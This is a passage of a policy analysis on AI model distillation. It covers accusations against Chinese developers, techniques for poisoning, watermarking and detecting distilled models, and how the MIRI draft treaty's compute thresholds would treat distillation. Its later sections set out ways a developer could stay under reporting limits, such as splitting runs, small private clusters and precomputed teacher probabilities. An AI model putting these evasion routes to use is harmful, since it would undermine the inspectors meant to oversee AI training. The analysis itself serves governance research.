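If distillation drove Chinese progress, the effect might show in the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI tracks that gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

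One would expect a steady lag whether companies learn from each new American model after its release, have less compute, or reproduce new methods after reading about them. The average lag therefore can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, examined the same index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). It estimates that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP takes the accusations seriously and wants stronger protection for American models, but it states that "convergence does not establish causation". It accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances and that test scores alone can't show how much came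 from distillation.

The timing doesn't support the stronger claims. Most of the narrowing happened before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic gives dates, and the gap widened again during 2025, when the US agencies say several companies were distilling heavily. This isn't strong evidence that distillation didn't help, because American companies were also spending far more on compute in those months, and the gap might have grown further without distillation.

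In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The best American model won on nearly every test, with the largest leads in software engineering and hacking tasks. This kind of government test also doesn't show where DeepSeek's abilities came from. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the teacher's text, and only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

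### What a treaty drafter can take from this

None of these companies shows what distillation can do under a low compute cap. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit in the MIRI draft. By the usual rule, pre-training the largest Qwen3 model took about

$$6 \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude and using banned Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* and OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If the accusation about the chips is true, part of Kimi K3's strength came from that hardware rather than from copying Claude.

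These companies are short of compute only by comparison with their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1 is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about ten times its estimate for R1. The closest thing to a result here is that developers with a tenth of the compute, helped to an unknown degree by distillation, stayed within several months of the leaders. Under a treaty, they would have to pre-train new models with less compute than they use now, and inspectors might count reinforcement learning toward the limit too. If the sceptics are right about where ability comes from, these limits would hurt the companies a good deal, however much text they had from a teacher model.

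The campaigns are better evidence of how hard it is to control access. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to stop them and could see all the traffic, yet it counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Alibaba at the peak. A treaty that allowed existing models to run but restricted the use of their outputs would face the same resellers. It would also have to deal with text passed from one company to another. SenseTime could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, and an inspector who found such text on a company's computers might struggle to prove where it came from.

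The teacher's computation is also hard to see from the student's side. Lambert describes distillation through a commercial service as a way to get more compute without owning the chips. When Alibaba queried Claude, Claude ran on hardware that served Anthropic, so an inspector in Alibaba's data centres would have found only the student's training. A treaty that counted teacher inference compute would therefore need records from the company that ran the teacher.

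In 2026 those records didn't settle the matter, even in the cases of companies whose conduct Anthropic described in detail. The records belonged to Anthropic, the companies' government dismissed them, and no third party had the right to examine them.

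## Tests of blocking and detecting distillation

In 2026 the teachers' owners had the best records of copying. A treaty could rely less on those records by making outputs harder to learn from, or by requiring developers to declare distillation and testing their models for undeclared teachers. Blocking has worked poorly so far. Methods that seriously limit what a student learns also hurt ordinary users, and milder methods protect less than early tests suggested. Detection is more promising because a student can carry clear statistical traces of its teacher. A tester usually needs the teacher's secret key, the student's logits or a good guess at what the student learned to find those traces.

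### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

A company can send its customers text without logits. This prevents training on the teacher's full probabilities and makes on-policy distillation impractical. Most customers lose little, since few need to know how likely each word was. But withholding logits does not stop anyone from training on the text itself, which is what the American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of doing.

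Hiding the reasoning trace makes a model harder to copy, because student models learn far less from answers alone. GPT, Claude and Gemini models now return the full answer with only a summary of the reasoning, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026). Summaries also help keep a model from revealing passwords it has memorised. But they prevent customers from checking each step, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that seeing how a model reached its answer strengthens customers' trust in it.

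A company can hide only so much from copiers without hurting other users. A researcher and a copier may both ask for the steps of a proof, the copier to train a model on them. Javaheri and colleagues point out that leaving some steps out would hurt both.

### Altering the text

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed leaving the reasoning visible but making it bad training material. The teacher's owner doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in, the *proxy*. It first works out the direction $g$ in which a change to the proxy's parameters $\theta_P$ would most quickly make the proxy worse at some task, such as mathematics. It then saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction. Before the teacher writes each token, both copies give their probabilities for every candidate $x$:

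$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards the same damage. The teacher therefore chooses its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the usual sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poison. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally.

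Savani and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion parameters each. The teacher still solved 70% of the mathematics problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

The method takes two extra passes through the proxy for every token. With these models, the passes add about 12 billion FLOP to the teacher's 14 billion, which nearly doubles the compute needed for each answer. For a 400-billion-parameter teacher, the same proxy would add only 1.5%.

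The larger damage is to the quality of the text. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the poisoned traces often contain nonsense words, broken grammar and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language partway through an English question. The final answers could still be correct, so testing only the teacher's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

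Later methods try to do less harm to the teacher's output. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that rewriting the trace after the teacher had finished it cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and that stronger students lost more. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also rewrites traces, and reports that human judges found the rewritten traces kept the original information. But *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) says that existing methods that greatly reduce the student's performance often notably reduce the teacher's accuracy too.

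Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. They also found that neither summaries nor the two milder strengths gave lasting protection against small student models learning mathematics. Nobody has published a similar test with a student model as large as those the accused companies train.

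The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses only for suspected copiers. This would spare most customers, but a company that suspected the wrong customer would sell that customer worse answers without telling them. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the text they receive for such countermeasures, and garbled reasoning is easy to spot.

None of these methods helps when one developer owns both the teacher and the student, because that developer has no reason to poison its own training data. The loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe is such a case.

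### Watermarks that reach the student

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how new Claude models will mark text. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well, and a random number normally determines which one the model uses. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

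Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a related method, developed at Meta. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes out exactly as often as it would without the watermark. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $R_v$, which someone with the key can recompute and add up.

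The watermark can pass to a student because the same key and preceding tokens always favour the same next tokens. A student trained on enough of the text learns to favour them too. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers generated by a newer Llama model. They varied the share of watermarked text and what the tester could access.

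| Tester's access to the student | Tester has the copied text | Tester has only similar text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Logits or weights | $p < 10^{-30}$ with 1% of the training text marked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 5% marked |
| Written answers only | $p < 10^{-10}$ with 1% marked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with about 10% marked |

Here $p$ is the chance of a result at least this strong from a student that had never trained on the marked text. The tests on written answers took about 10,000 queries. They worked much better when the watermark depended on one preceding token than when it depended on four, because short sequences recur more often in the training text.

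A teacher's owner may have the copied text in its logs without knowing which parts a copier used. The 2024 test still gave $p < 10^{-30}$ when the student had been trained on a tenth of the logged text. In that case, the tester had access to the student's logits, and 5% of the student's training text was marked.

Unlike antidistillation, watermarking seems to have almost no downside for users. People comparing 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages saw no difference in quality with the TextSeal watermark, which added at most 0.3% to the time needed to generate each token. Watermarking doesn't impair the student's performance either. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 79.9% on school mathematics after training on marked traces and 75.5% after training on unmarked ones. The test detected the mark with $p$ around $10^{-110}$, but it used the student's predictions on the same traces the student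 had trained on.

Inspectors are more likely to have only the suspect's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues built a test for that case in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They take a small, unrelated model and calculate how its parameters would shift if it trained on the suspect's answers. They do the same for the teacher's text under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the shifts that ordinary models' text would also cause, they check which key's shift most resembles the suspect's. The real key has a 0.1% chance of coming first out of 1,000 by luck.

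They tried the test on 1,200 student models of 24 designs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the task anyway.

The 45% detection rate would be useful for screening. If an inspector tested 1,000 models, of which 20 were undeclared students of the watermarked teacher, the test would catch about nine of the 20 and wrongly flag about one other model.

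Detection would often be harder in real cases. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark. Detection also depends on the subject of the questions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 83% of students when the questions came from their training dataset, but only 10% with simpler school mathematics and 4% with programming. Neither further reinforcement learning nor compression that left the student usable had much effect on detection. Other kinds of further training could reduce detection to chance, although a test using the student's logits and the original traces still found the mark in most cases.

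Watermarks may be weakest in the text most valuable to copiers. Anthropic says its watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, where there is often only one right choice, and many of the exchanges it reported in 2026 were programming sessions. Most of the reported exchanges took place before the marking duty began, so the text copiers have already collected probably carries no such mark.

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a proxy to find the marked tokens that a student is most likely to absorb. On school mathematics, this gave a $p$ of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a standard watermark at the same teacher accuracy. Stronger marks made the teacher worse, and in one test it solved only 52% of the problems. The researchers therefore expect companies to use the method only on suspicious traffic.

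*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a teacher can leave a detectable pattern in how a student solves problems and presents its answers, even if the teacher only scores those answers and the student never trains on the teacher's text. This matters because Anthropic says several Chinese companies used Claude as a grader.

### Tests without a watermark

Teachers also leave unintended traces in their students. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that students copied their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns, but that shared phrases did not reliably identify a student's teacher.

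A stronger method compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take text from several possible teachers and calculate

$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss on a candidate teacher's text and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. A large $f$ means that the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher. The tester needs logits from both versions of the suspect but doesn't need its training data.

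When the candidates included the real teacher, the method almost always identified it. It picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven of the public R1 students tested, including s1.1. In a separate experiment, training on just 32 examples was enough to reveal the teacher.

Deciding whether a model had been distilled from any of the listed teachers was harder. Rawat and colleagues called a model distilled if the gap between the top two candidates exceeded a threshold. They tested each model once with its real teacher on the list and once without, so guessing would be right half the time.

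| Models tested | How they set the threshold | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 19 students made for the study | On the same students | 85.5% |
| The same 19 | Without the student model being tested | 82.9% |
| The same 19 | Without the teacher being tested | 60.5% |
| Seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 | On the 19 students | 53.6% |
| The same seven | On the other six | 92.9% |

The method works well on new students of a familiar teacher but not on students of an unfamiliar one. A stricter test, which required agreement between two sets of questions, still named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases when the real teacher was unfamiliar and missing from the list. An inspector would face the same situation with a secret teacher whose students they had never seen.

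The method never identified R1 as the teacher when the tester had only R1's final answers. Hiding or summarizing a teacher's reasoning therefore also makes copying harder to prove for everyone except the teacher's owner, who still has the full reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also applied the method to disputed models. R1 ranked first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top among possible teachers of R1. The researchers call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another and real models may have had several teachers.

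*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) tests for distillation using the student's weights, without the teacher's weights or the training data. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) needs only answers from both models. It trains stand-in models to imitate them and compares the stand-ins' internal workings.

Other tests check whether a developer built a model from another model's parameters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models memorizing recent training text better than earlier text. If a suspect model's output reflects the order in which someone else's model was trained on its data, the suspect probably descends from that model. The tester can provably control the false-positive rate but needs to know the original training order.

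Tests based on general similarity are less reliable. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that independently built models can resemble each other and that heavy modification can hide a real relationship between models.

### Telling ordinary use from data production

A treaty could instead try to detect distillation while the teacher is running. The chips do the same calculation whether the teacher is answering a customer or producing training text. An answer becomes training data only when someone later uses it to train a model.

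The computation needn't stand out either. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 chip-hours to create its student models' training data, equivalent to about 30 chips running for a week. At the same rate, generating a trillion tokens would occupy about 140 chips for a year, which would be hard to notice in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

Chip use might still give an inspector some hints. Public demand should rise and fall over the day, while a job that generates training text can run steadily at full load. But processing large batches of customers' documents overnight looks similar, as do the long tests companies run on their own models. So does reinforcement learning, because the model being trained generates huge numbers of answers.

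A teacher's complete output probabilities would be easier to notice than its text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, they take up 300 kilobytes for each token of text. For a trillion tokens, that is 300 petabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for the text. A developer that stored probabilities for only the most likely tokens would need far less space, so the absence of huge files would be weak evidence against distillation.

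Companies have more evidence to examine when the copier is a customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more heavily than normal, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also want providers and resellers to compare records, because copiers spread their requests among them. Javaheri and colleagues agree that groups of related requests reveal more than single ones. They add that existing defences of this kind seem to find most campaigns only afterwards.

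These signals disappear when a developer runs its own teacher. An inspector would then have to trace the teacher's outputs by checking who received them, whether the developer kept them and whether they ended up in a training set. That requires access to storage and software records, which chip monitoring alone wouldn't provide and which may contain customers' private conversations.

### Open-weight teachers and text already in circulation

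Controls on outputs depend on a company controlling the copier's access to the teacher. With an open-weight teacher, the copier runs the model itself, so it gets complete logits and reasoning traces and leaves no customer records. It can also leave out any watermark that the usual software would add. Researchers have instead trained the watermark into a model's parameters, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models lost the ability to produce watermarked text after fine-tuning on ordinary text.

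Detecting distillation by comparing a suspected student's text with the teacher's is easier when the teacher's weights are open, because anyone can generate unlimited text from the teacher, including its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's weights are open, which is partly why the test on its students went so well.

Developers can also get teacher-written text without access to the teacher. The datasets behind s1 and OpenThoughts are public, and people post chatbots' answers widely online. A developer can train on such text without meaning to. According to the 2024 watermark study, this can happen when workers hired to write training examples get ChatGPT to write them.

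A law would have to say how much training text from a teacher model counts as distillation. A ban on any such text would make almost every new model illegal, while a rule about intent would be hard to enforce. The tests don't supply a limit because they differ in sensitivity. One can identify a teacher after 32 examples, while another detects nothing when a tenth of the traces are watermarked.

### Which rules these techniques could support

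A rule restricting outputs could work for closed models by requiring the companies that run them to withhold logits, show full reasoning only to customers whose identity they have checked, and report suspicious traffic. Inspectors could verify the first two requirements by becoming customers. These requirements would slow down outsiders but would not stop a developer from distilling its own teacher model. A duty to poison outputs would make little sense at present, because it would degrade a lawful service for uncertain protection.

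A duty to declare distillation has better technical support. Owners of closed models could deposit their watermark keys with an inspectorate, and developers could give the inspectorate logits and earlier versions of each new model. A positive test would be good grounds for demanding the training data, which could show whether the text came from a teacher directly or from the web. The MIRI draft's inspection powers would matter for obtaining that data, because a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer it. A negative test would be much weaker evidence that no distillation had taken place.

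None of these tests measures how many tokens a teacher generated, so none could support a rule that counts teacher inference compute. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would need usage records from whoever ran the teacher. Teacher training compute is easier to count if a test identifies the teacher and its owner has declared the figure. Tests for copied parameters could likewise make it easier to count the training compute of a student's starting model, which is usually far greater than the compute used for the distillation itself.

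## How the MIRI draft agreement treats distillation

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 does not mention distillation or synthetic data in any of its fifteen articles, or in its appendices on preparatory steps, stages of adoption and locating chips. Its limits apply to the student's training and mostly do not count the teacher's computation. Large distillation runs would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but the best-known student models were trained with too little computation to need it.

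### What the draft counts

The draft sets three thresholds, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses that need further study.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance and needs inspectors' approval |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, for post-training | Banned |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, for any training | Banned |

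Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its examples. A teacher's parameters don't change while it writes answers or computes probabilities for a student, so running a teacher is not a training run. The draft has no separate limit on the compute a teacher uses for inference.

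The wording is less clear when the teacher runs during the student's training, as it does in on-policy distillation. The teacher's calculations are then arguably part of the process that optimizes the student's parameters. The list of examples supports this reading because it includes reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, not updating parameters. On this reading, the teacher's computation would count if it scored text while the student trained, but developers could avoid the count by computing and storing the same probabilities beforehand.

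### Two students under the thresholds

The table applies the thresholds to two students from earlier sections. The first has 8 billion parameters and trains from scratch on 200 billion tokens with a hypothetical 400-billion-parameter teacher. The second is DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and learned from R1's written solutions. Only the top row follows the draft's wording.

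| What counts | 8-billion student | DeepSeek's 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Student training | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP: no report | $1.7$ to $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP: no report |
| Student training and teacher inference | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP: approval needed | $2 \times 10^{21}$ to $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP: approval needed only at the high end |
| Student training, teacher inference and teacher training | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP: banned | about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP: banned |

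The middle row gives a wide range for DeepSeek's student because the two earlier estimates of teacher inference differ 60-fold. If the draft counted teacher inference, whether DeepSeek had to file a report could depend on which estimate was used.

Both students could be trained on 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter student would take about a week and DeepSeek's between one and two days. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

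Sixteen chips could also run the 400-billion-parameter teacher, if its owner had published the parameters. Processing 200 billion tokens at the same rate would take just under four months. A developer could therefore do the entire distillation on private hardware without reporting anything.

However, the 8-billion-parameter student would not be very capable. If distillation saved half the compute, the student would match an ordinary model trained with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of what Alibaba used to pre-train its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DeepSeek's student is the more serious case because, although its own training took even less compute, it started from a model that Alibaba had pre-trained with $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than three times the draft's limit for a new model.

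### The limit on post-training

The draft treats any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. A student like DeepSeek's would therefore have a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have open weights, so the agreement could not stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications.

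Distillation can achieve a lot with a small modification to a model. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a developer could train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens of teacher-written text without filing a report, twelve times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used. With the inspectors' approval, the developer could use about 520 billion.

The limit would affect the largest campaigns that Anthropic reported. If the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all the text MiniMax collected would take $2.5$ to $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so it would need approval. Training the model on all the text Alibaba collected would take $3$ to $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which the draft bans for an existing model. A developer could use all of Alibaba's text to pre-train a new model of that size if the inspectors agreed.

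The clause covers further training of an old model, but not training a new model on an old model's outputs. If a developer gives a new student random starting parameters and trains it to match an old model's probabilities, the run counts as pre-training and can use up to $10^{24}$ FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron method, which prunes an old model before distillation, is harder to classify because an inspector could call the result either a new model or a modified old one.

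The post-training limit may also give developers a reason to prefer distillation to reinforcement learning, because they might need permission to produce a reasoning ability directly but not to copy it from a model that already has it. The 101,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would come to about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at full rated speed. The run would have broken the limit if the chips averaged more than about 28% of that speed, but DeepSeek doesn't report the average. Distilling the results into a 32-billion-parameter student took at most a fortieth of the limit. In the Qwen team's small-model experiment, reinforcement learning would come to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on H100 chips at full speed, which is above the reporting threshold, while on-policy distillation would come to about $6 \times 10^{21}$, which is below it.

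Article IV also doesn't settle whether successive runs on one model count toward the same total. A developer could post-train a model ten times, with $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP each time, and use $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP without a report. Inspectors might answer that the ten runs form a single process, since the definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training". That argument would be convincing if the developer had planned the rounds together, but weaker if it had updated its model each month with new text from a teacher.

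### Inspection above the reporting threshold

A developer who plans a training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP must give all the training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that would administer the agreement. The CTB can also demand other documents, so it could ask where the data came from. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the training site, before it begins. Either side can refuse or require changes. During training, the CTB can request copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

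These powers would let inspectors stop any distillation run they know about. But the draft contains no guidance on text generated by a teacher model. Two inspectors who found the same trillion tokens of GPT output in two datasets could reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule. It would also be difficult to identify such text if the developer concealed its origin, given the limits of the detection methods described in the last section.

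Runs above the reporting threshold may use only techniques on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. Scher and colleagues don't supply the list, so the CTB would have to decide whether distillation belonged on it. Inspectors compare the list with the training code, so leaving distillation off would work better against distillation from probabilities than against training on a teacher's written answers. Code for distillation from probabilities is easy to recognise because it has to load the teacher's probabilities and compare the student's with them. Training on a teacher's written answers uses the same code as training on any other text, and the whitelist covers only methods, not data.

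Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, developers need no approval and can use techniques that aren't on the list. The disclosure rules would therefore not have applied to s1 or to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. A developer who expected the inspectors to object could often use less data. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that careful selection of examples would make up for part of the lost performance.

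### Restrictions on research

Article VIII has no FLOP threshold, so it is the part of the draft most likely to cover small student models. It restricts research into training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose systems approaching superintelligence. It also restricts methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The CTB would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, which means that governments would monitor it. Nobody in a member country could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research.

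Using a known method may not count as research, though, since an engineer who repeated DeepSeek's published method with new problems would discover nothing. It would also be hard to argue that distillation was designed to evade the thresholds, because Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it ten years before Scher and colleagues proposed those thresholds. The evasion clause would apply more clearly to a developer who invented a new form of distillation to keep runs just under the limit.

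Attempts to improve distillation are more likely to fall under Article VIII. Guha and colleagues, for example, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best training text for a 7-billion-parameter student, and each experiment was far too small for Article IV to cover. The CTB could reasonably restrict such work, but it would first have to decide whether the reduction in computation was dramatic. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it 7.2-fold.

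On that trend, a twofold saving in pre-training is worth less than eight months of ordinary progress. The tenfold saving that the Qwen team found in post-training is larger than the saving from the transformer, but it comes from one experiment and applies only to the last stage of training. Developers already know the methods behind both savings, so Article VIII could only stop the savings from growing.

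Enforcement would depend heavily on knowing who the researchers are. Article IX suggests interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such tracking plausible for frontier research. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and copying the s1 recipe takes skills closer to that group's.

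### Access to teachers

The draft deliberately lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues cite running current versions of ChatGPT as one legitimate use of chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would check that monitored facilities are not using their chips for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. No article limits what customers may do with a model's answers or requires companies to withhold logits and reasoning traces.

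Some of the proposed checks would have little effect on a teacher model. For example, the CTB could require slow connections between chips, because training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Chips with slow connections could not take part in a large training run, but they could still run a teacher that answers questions and writes training text for a student.

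Other checks could provide the records that a rule on teacher inference would need. Facility operators might have to declare what their chips are doing, and the CTB could rerun some of the declared work to confirm it. An inspector might then learn that a company had spent a month generating mathematics solutions, but would have no reason to object under the current wording. Teacher models run on private clusters of up to 16 H100s would leave no such records.

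The draft's notes mention one restriction on outputs, which members could adopt later if controls on chip exports weren't enough. They could bar non-members from using AI models through APIs, the interfaces that let customers' software send requests to a model. This would make distilling closed models harder for countries outside the agreement, though they might get around the ban by using resellers, as the Chinese companies did. The ban wouldn't affect developers inside member countries or distillation from open-weight teachers.

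The supply of teacher models could also grow after the agreement took effect. The CTB may let some projects exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology or safety tests. It would oversee these runs and could presumably restrict access to the finished models, but the draft doesn't require such restrictions. If a non-member trained a stronger model and published it, no article would clearly forbid people in member countries from running it, unless it qualified as superintelligence. Members could respond to the training with sanctions or even military action, but these measures would not remove copies already in circulation.

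A teacher trained illegally inside a member country raises a similar problem. The government has to halt the training run and report it, and the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware. The draft has no specific rule for student models already distilled from the teacher. If the Council found them, it could use its general power to restrict a country's AI activities.

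### The likely defence

Scher and colleagues don't discuss distillation by name, but their notes suggest how they would defend the draft. They write that models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They expect restrictions on research to slow further improvement, and the draft lets the CTB lower the thresholds if small runs become dangerous. They also say more generally that innovations making "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" would be a major risk and might come with little warning.

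The observation about innocuous models is reassuring about the 8-billion-parameter student, since nearly all the computation used to train its own parameters comes from a run of about that size. It doesn't apply to DeepSeek's student, whose parameters come almost entirely from Alibaba's far larger pre-training run. We can infer little about a large model that a small run has improved from evidence that small models are harmless. Scher and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that new prompting methods might make an old model perform much better. s1's thousand training examples seem to have had a similar effect on Qwen2.5.

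Lower thresholds would only partly solve the problem. The CTB would have to cut the reporting threshold four- to sixfold to cover DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, and about 2,000-fold to cover s1. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 chip could complete a run the size of s1's in about 75 minutes. Universities and hobbyists do so much training at that scale that no one could inspect it all. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit on private clusters might have to fall from 16 chips to 8, but they expect clusters below 100 chips to be hard to find even now. Training DeepSeek's student on 8 chips would still take less than four days.

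The CTB might also be slow to notice that the thresholds need lowering. It can require tests of models from declared training runs, and it would use the results to decide whether the thresholds are still safe. But developers don't have to declare runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, so the tests would leave out the student models most likely to show that the thresholds were too high. If the CTB did find a problem, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days. Keeping the change in place longer would require the Executive Council's approval, which either the United States or China could block.

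Changing the definition might work better than lowering the threshold. The CTB can propose new technical definitions without a formal amendment, again subject to a veto. A new definition could count teacher inference, or the pre-training of the student's starting model, toward the student's total. Counting teacher inference would bring the 8-billion-parameter student under inspection, but perhaps not DeepSeek's. Counting the starting model's pre-training would cover DeepSeek's student and s1, along with every other modification of a large open-weight model, however minor. The draft uses a separate post-training threshold to avoid banning all such modifications.

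How much these gaps matter depends on which of the two worries about distillation is at issue. Spreading existing abilities is a mild worry if the teachers are harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, but models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more intrusive measures than the ones they propose. A capable closed model could at least stay in a monitored facility, where inspectors could have it shut down, but a student that had learned its dangerous abilities might run on a private cluster. An agreement signed after such models existed would therefore also need a rule on outputs.

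The draft offers better protection against students that surpass every existing model. Nobody has shown that repeatedly training a model on its own best answers can produce such a student. Anyone who tried would have to experiment with new methods, and Article VIII covers research at any scale if it would greatly increase a general-purpose model's abilities. The draft would also restrict reinforcement learning, the most successful method of this kind so far, once a run passed $10^{23}$ FLOP.

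Even so, a single round of retraining could be small enough to escape Article IV. When DeepSeek retrained a fresh copy of R1's base model on an earlier version's solutions, it used roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, assuming two passes through the data. The model's size would be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. The draft also limits private clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s. Ordinary training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, so such a cluster could train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion. Developers could instead train a small set of added parameters, though the model may learn less that way. Otherwise they would have to use a monitored facility, where inspectors could at least see that a run was taking place.

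### The earlier draft and the 2026 summary

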